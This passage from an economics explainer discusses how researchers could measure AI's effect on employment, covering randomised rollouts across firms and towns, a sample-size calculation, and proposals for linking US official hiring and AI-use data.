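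Trials that give AI tools to individual workers also leave out the effects of reorganisation. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot in which workers mostly used the tool for tasks they could do without coordinating with others. Employment may change more when an employer redesigns a whole department, which no single worker can do.

### Random rollout across firms and towns

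A trial that randomly assigned firms could capture changes in hiring, because firms make the hiring decisions. Researchers couldn't easily stop the control group from using AI, since any firm can buy a subscription, but they could offer a random half of firms free tools, training and help with reorganising work. The difference in employment between the two halves would measure the effect of the offer.

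Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose firms' annual employment growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible for small firms. A standard rule for the number of firms needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is:

firms per group = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Detecting a 2% effect would take 16 × (30 / 2)² = 3,600 firms in each group. But if the offer raised adoption by only 30 percentage points, because some firms would ignore it and others would have bought AI anyway, the average effect of the offer would be 0.6%, and the trial would need 40,000 firms in each group. Adjusting for firms' past growth or focusing on hiring in one occupation could reduce these numbers.

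A lottery among firms still wouldn't reveal whether the winners took jobs from their rivals. For that, researchers could randomise twice, choosing some towns for the programme and then half of the firms in those towns. Suppose the two halves employ equal numbers of people and employment changes as follows:

| Firms | Employment growth |
|---|---|
| Offered AI, in chosen towns | +6% |
| Not offered AI, in chosen towns | −2% |
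| All firms in other towns | +1% |

Comparing firms within the chosen towns gives an effect of 8 points. Compared with firms in the other towns, the firms offered AI gained only 5 points and their neighbours lost 3. Total employment grew by 2% in the chosen towns and 1% elsewhere, so the programme raised it by one point. Comparing towns recovers the local part of the missing intercept.

The design would suit accountants, clinics and estate agents, whose customers mostly live nearby, but would work badly for software companies, whose rivals may be on another continent. It also couldn't measure the effects of changes that reach every town, such as a fall in interest rates or a widespread belief that AI will soon replace junior staff.

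### Better official data

Most of these designs would benefit from records that show both whether an employer uses AI and whom it hires. American agencies already collect much of this information, but in separate places. Several of Goldschlag's eleven proposals for improving official statistics would address the problems above.

The most useful proposal for studying adoption is to link the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use to its database of employers and employees. Researchers could then compare hiring, departures and employment at firms that use AI with those at other firms, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, but across the United States. Chequer and colleagues' work shows that the agencies can link data this way. Goldschlag also wants AI developers to share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, under strict privacy rules, so that research would depend less on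 which firms answer surveys.

Goldschlag suggests two ways to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Census Bureau could extract the occupations people write on their income tax returns, or states could require employers to report occupations with their unemployment-insurance records, as Washington state has begun to do. Researchers could then check the ADP findings against data covering nearly all American jobs, with a delay of about three quarters.

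Hiring data could arrive much sooner. Employers must report each new hire to a state directory within 20 days, and states send these reports to a national directory at least twice a month. Combining the national directory with the workforce records would help show whether firms changed their hiring before they adopted AI, in anticipation of it, or afterward.

Other proposals would cover people and firms that current studies leave out. Better tracking of new AI companies would help count jobs at firms too young for a balanced panel. Linking more university records to employment records would let researchers follow graduates who never got a first job in their field and so don't appear in any employer's files.

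Goldschlag also proposes asking employers, in the monthly survey of job openings and turnover, how many hires and separations resulted from AI. This would measure the number of workers affected, while current surveys show only whether AI increased or decreased employment. It would still rely on employers' guesses about what they would have done without AI.

Linked records alone wouldn't solve the selection problem, because they would give a more accurate account of what adopters did but not of what they would have done without AI. But they would make random rollouts much cheaper to study. If a state had more applicants for AI training grants than money and chose among them by lottery, researchers could follow the winners and losers for years through records that employers already file.
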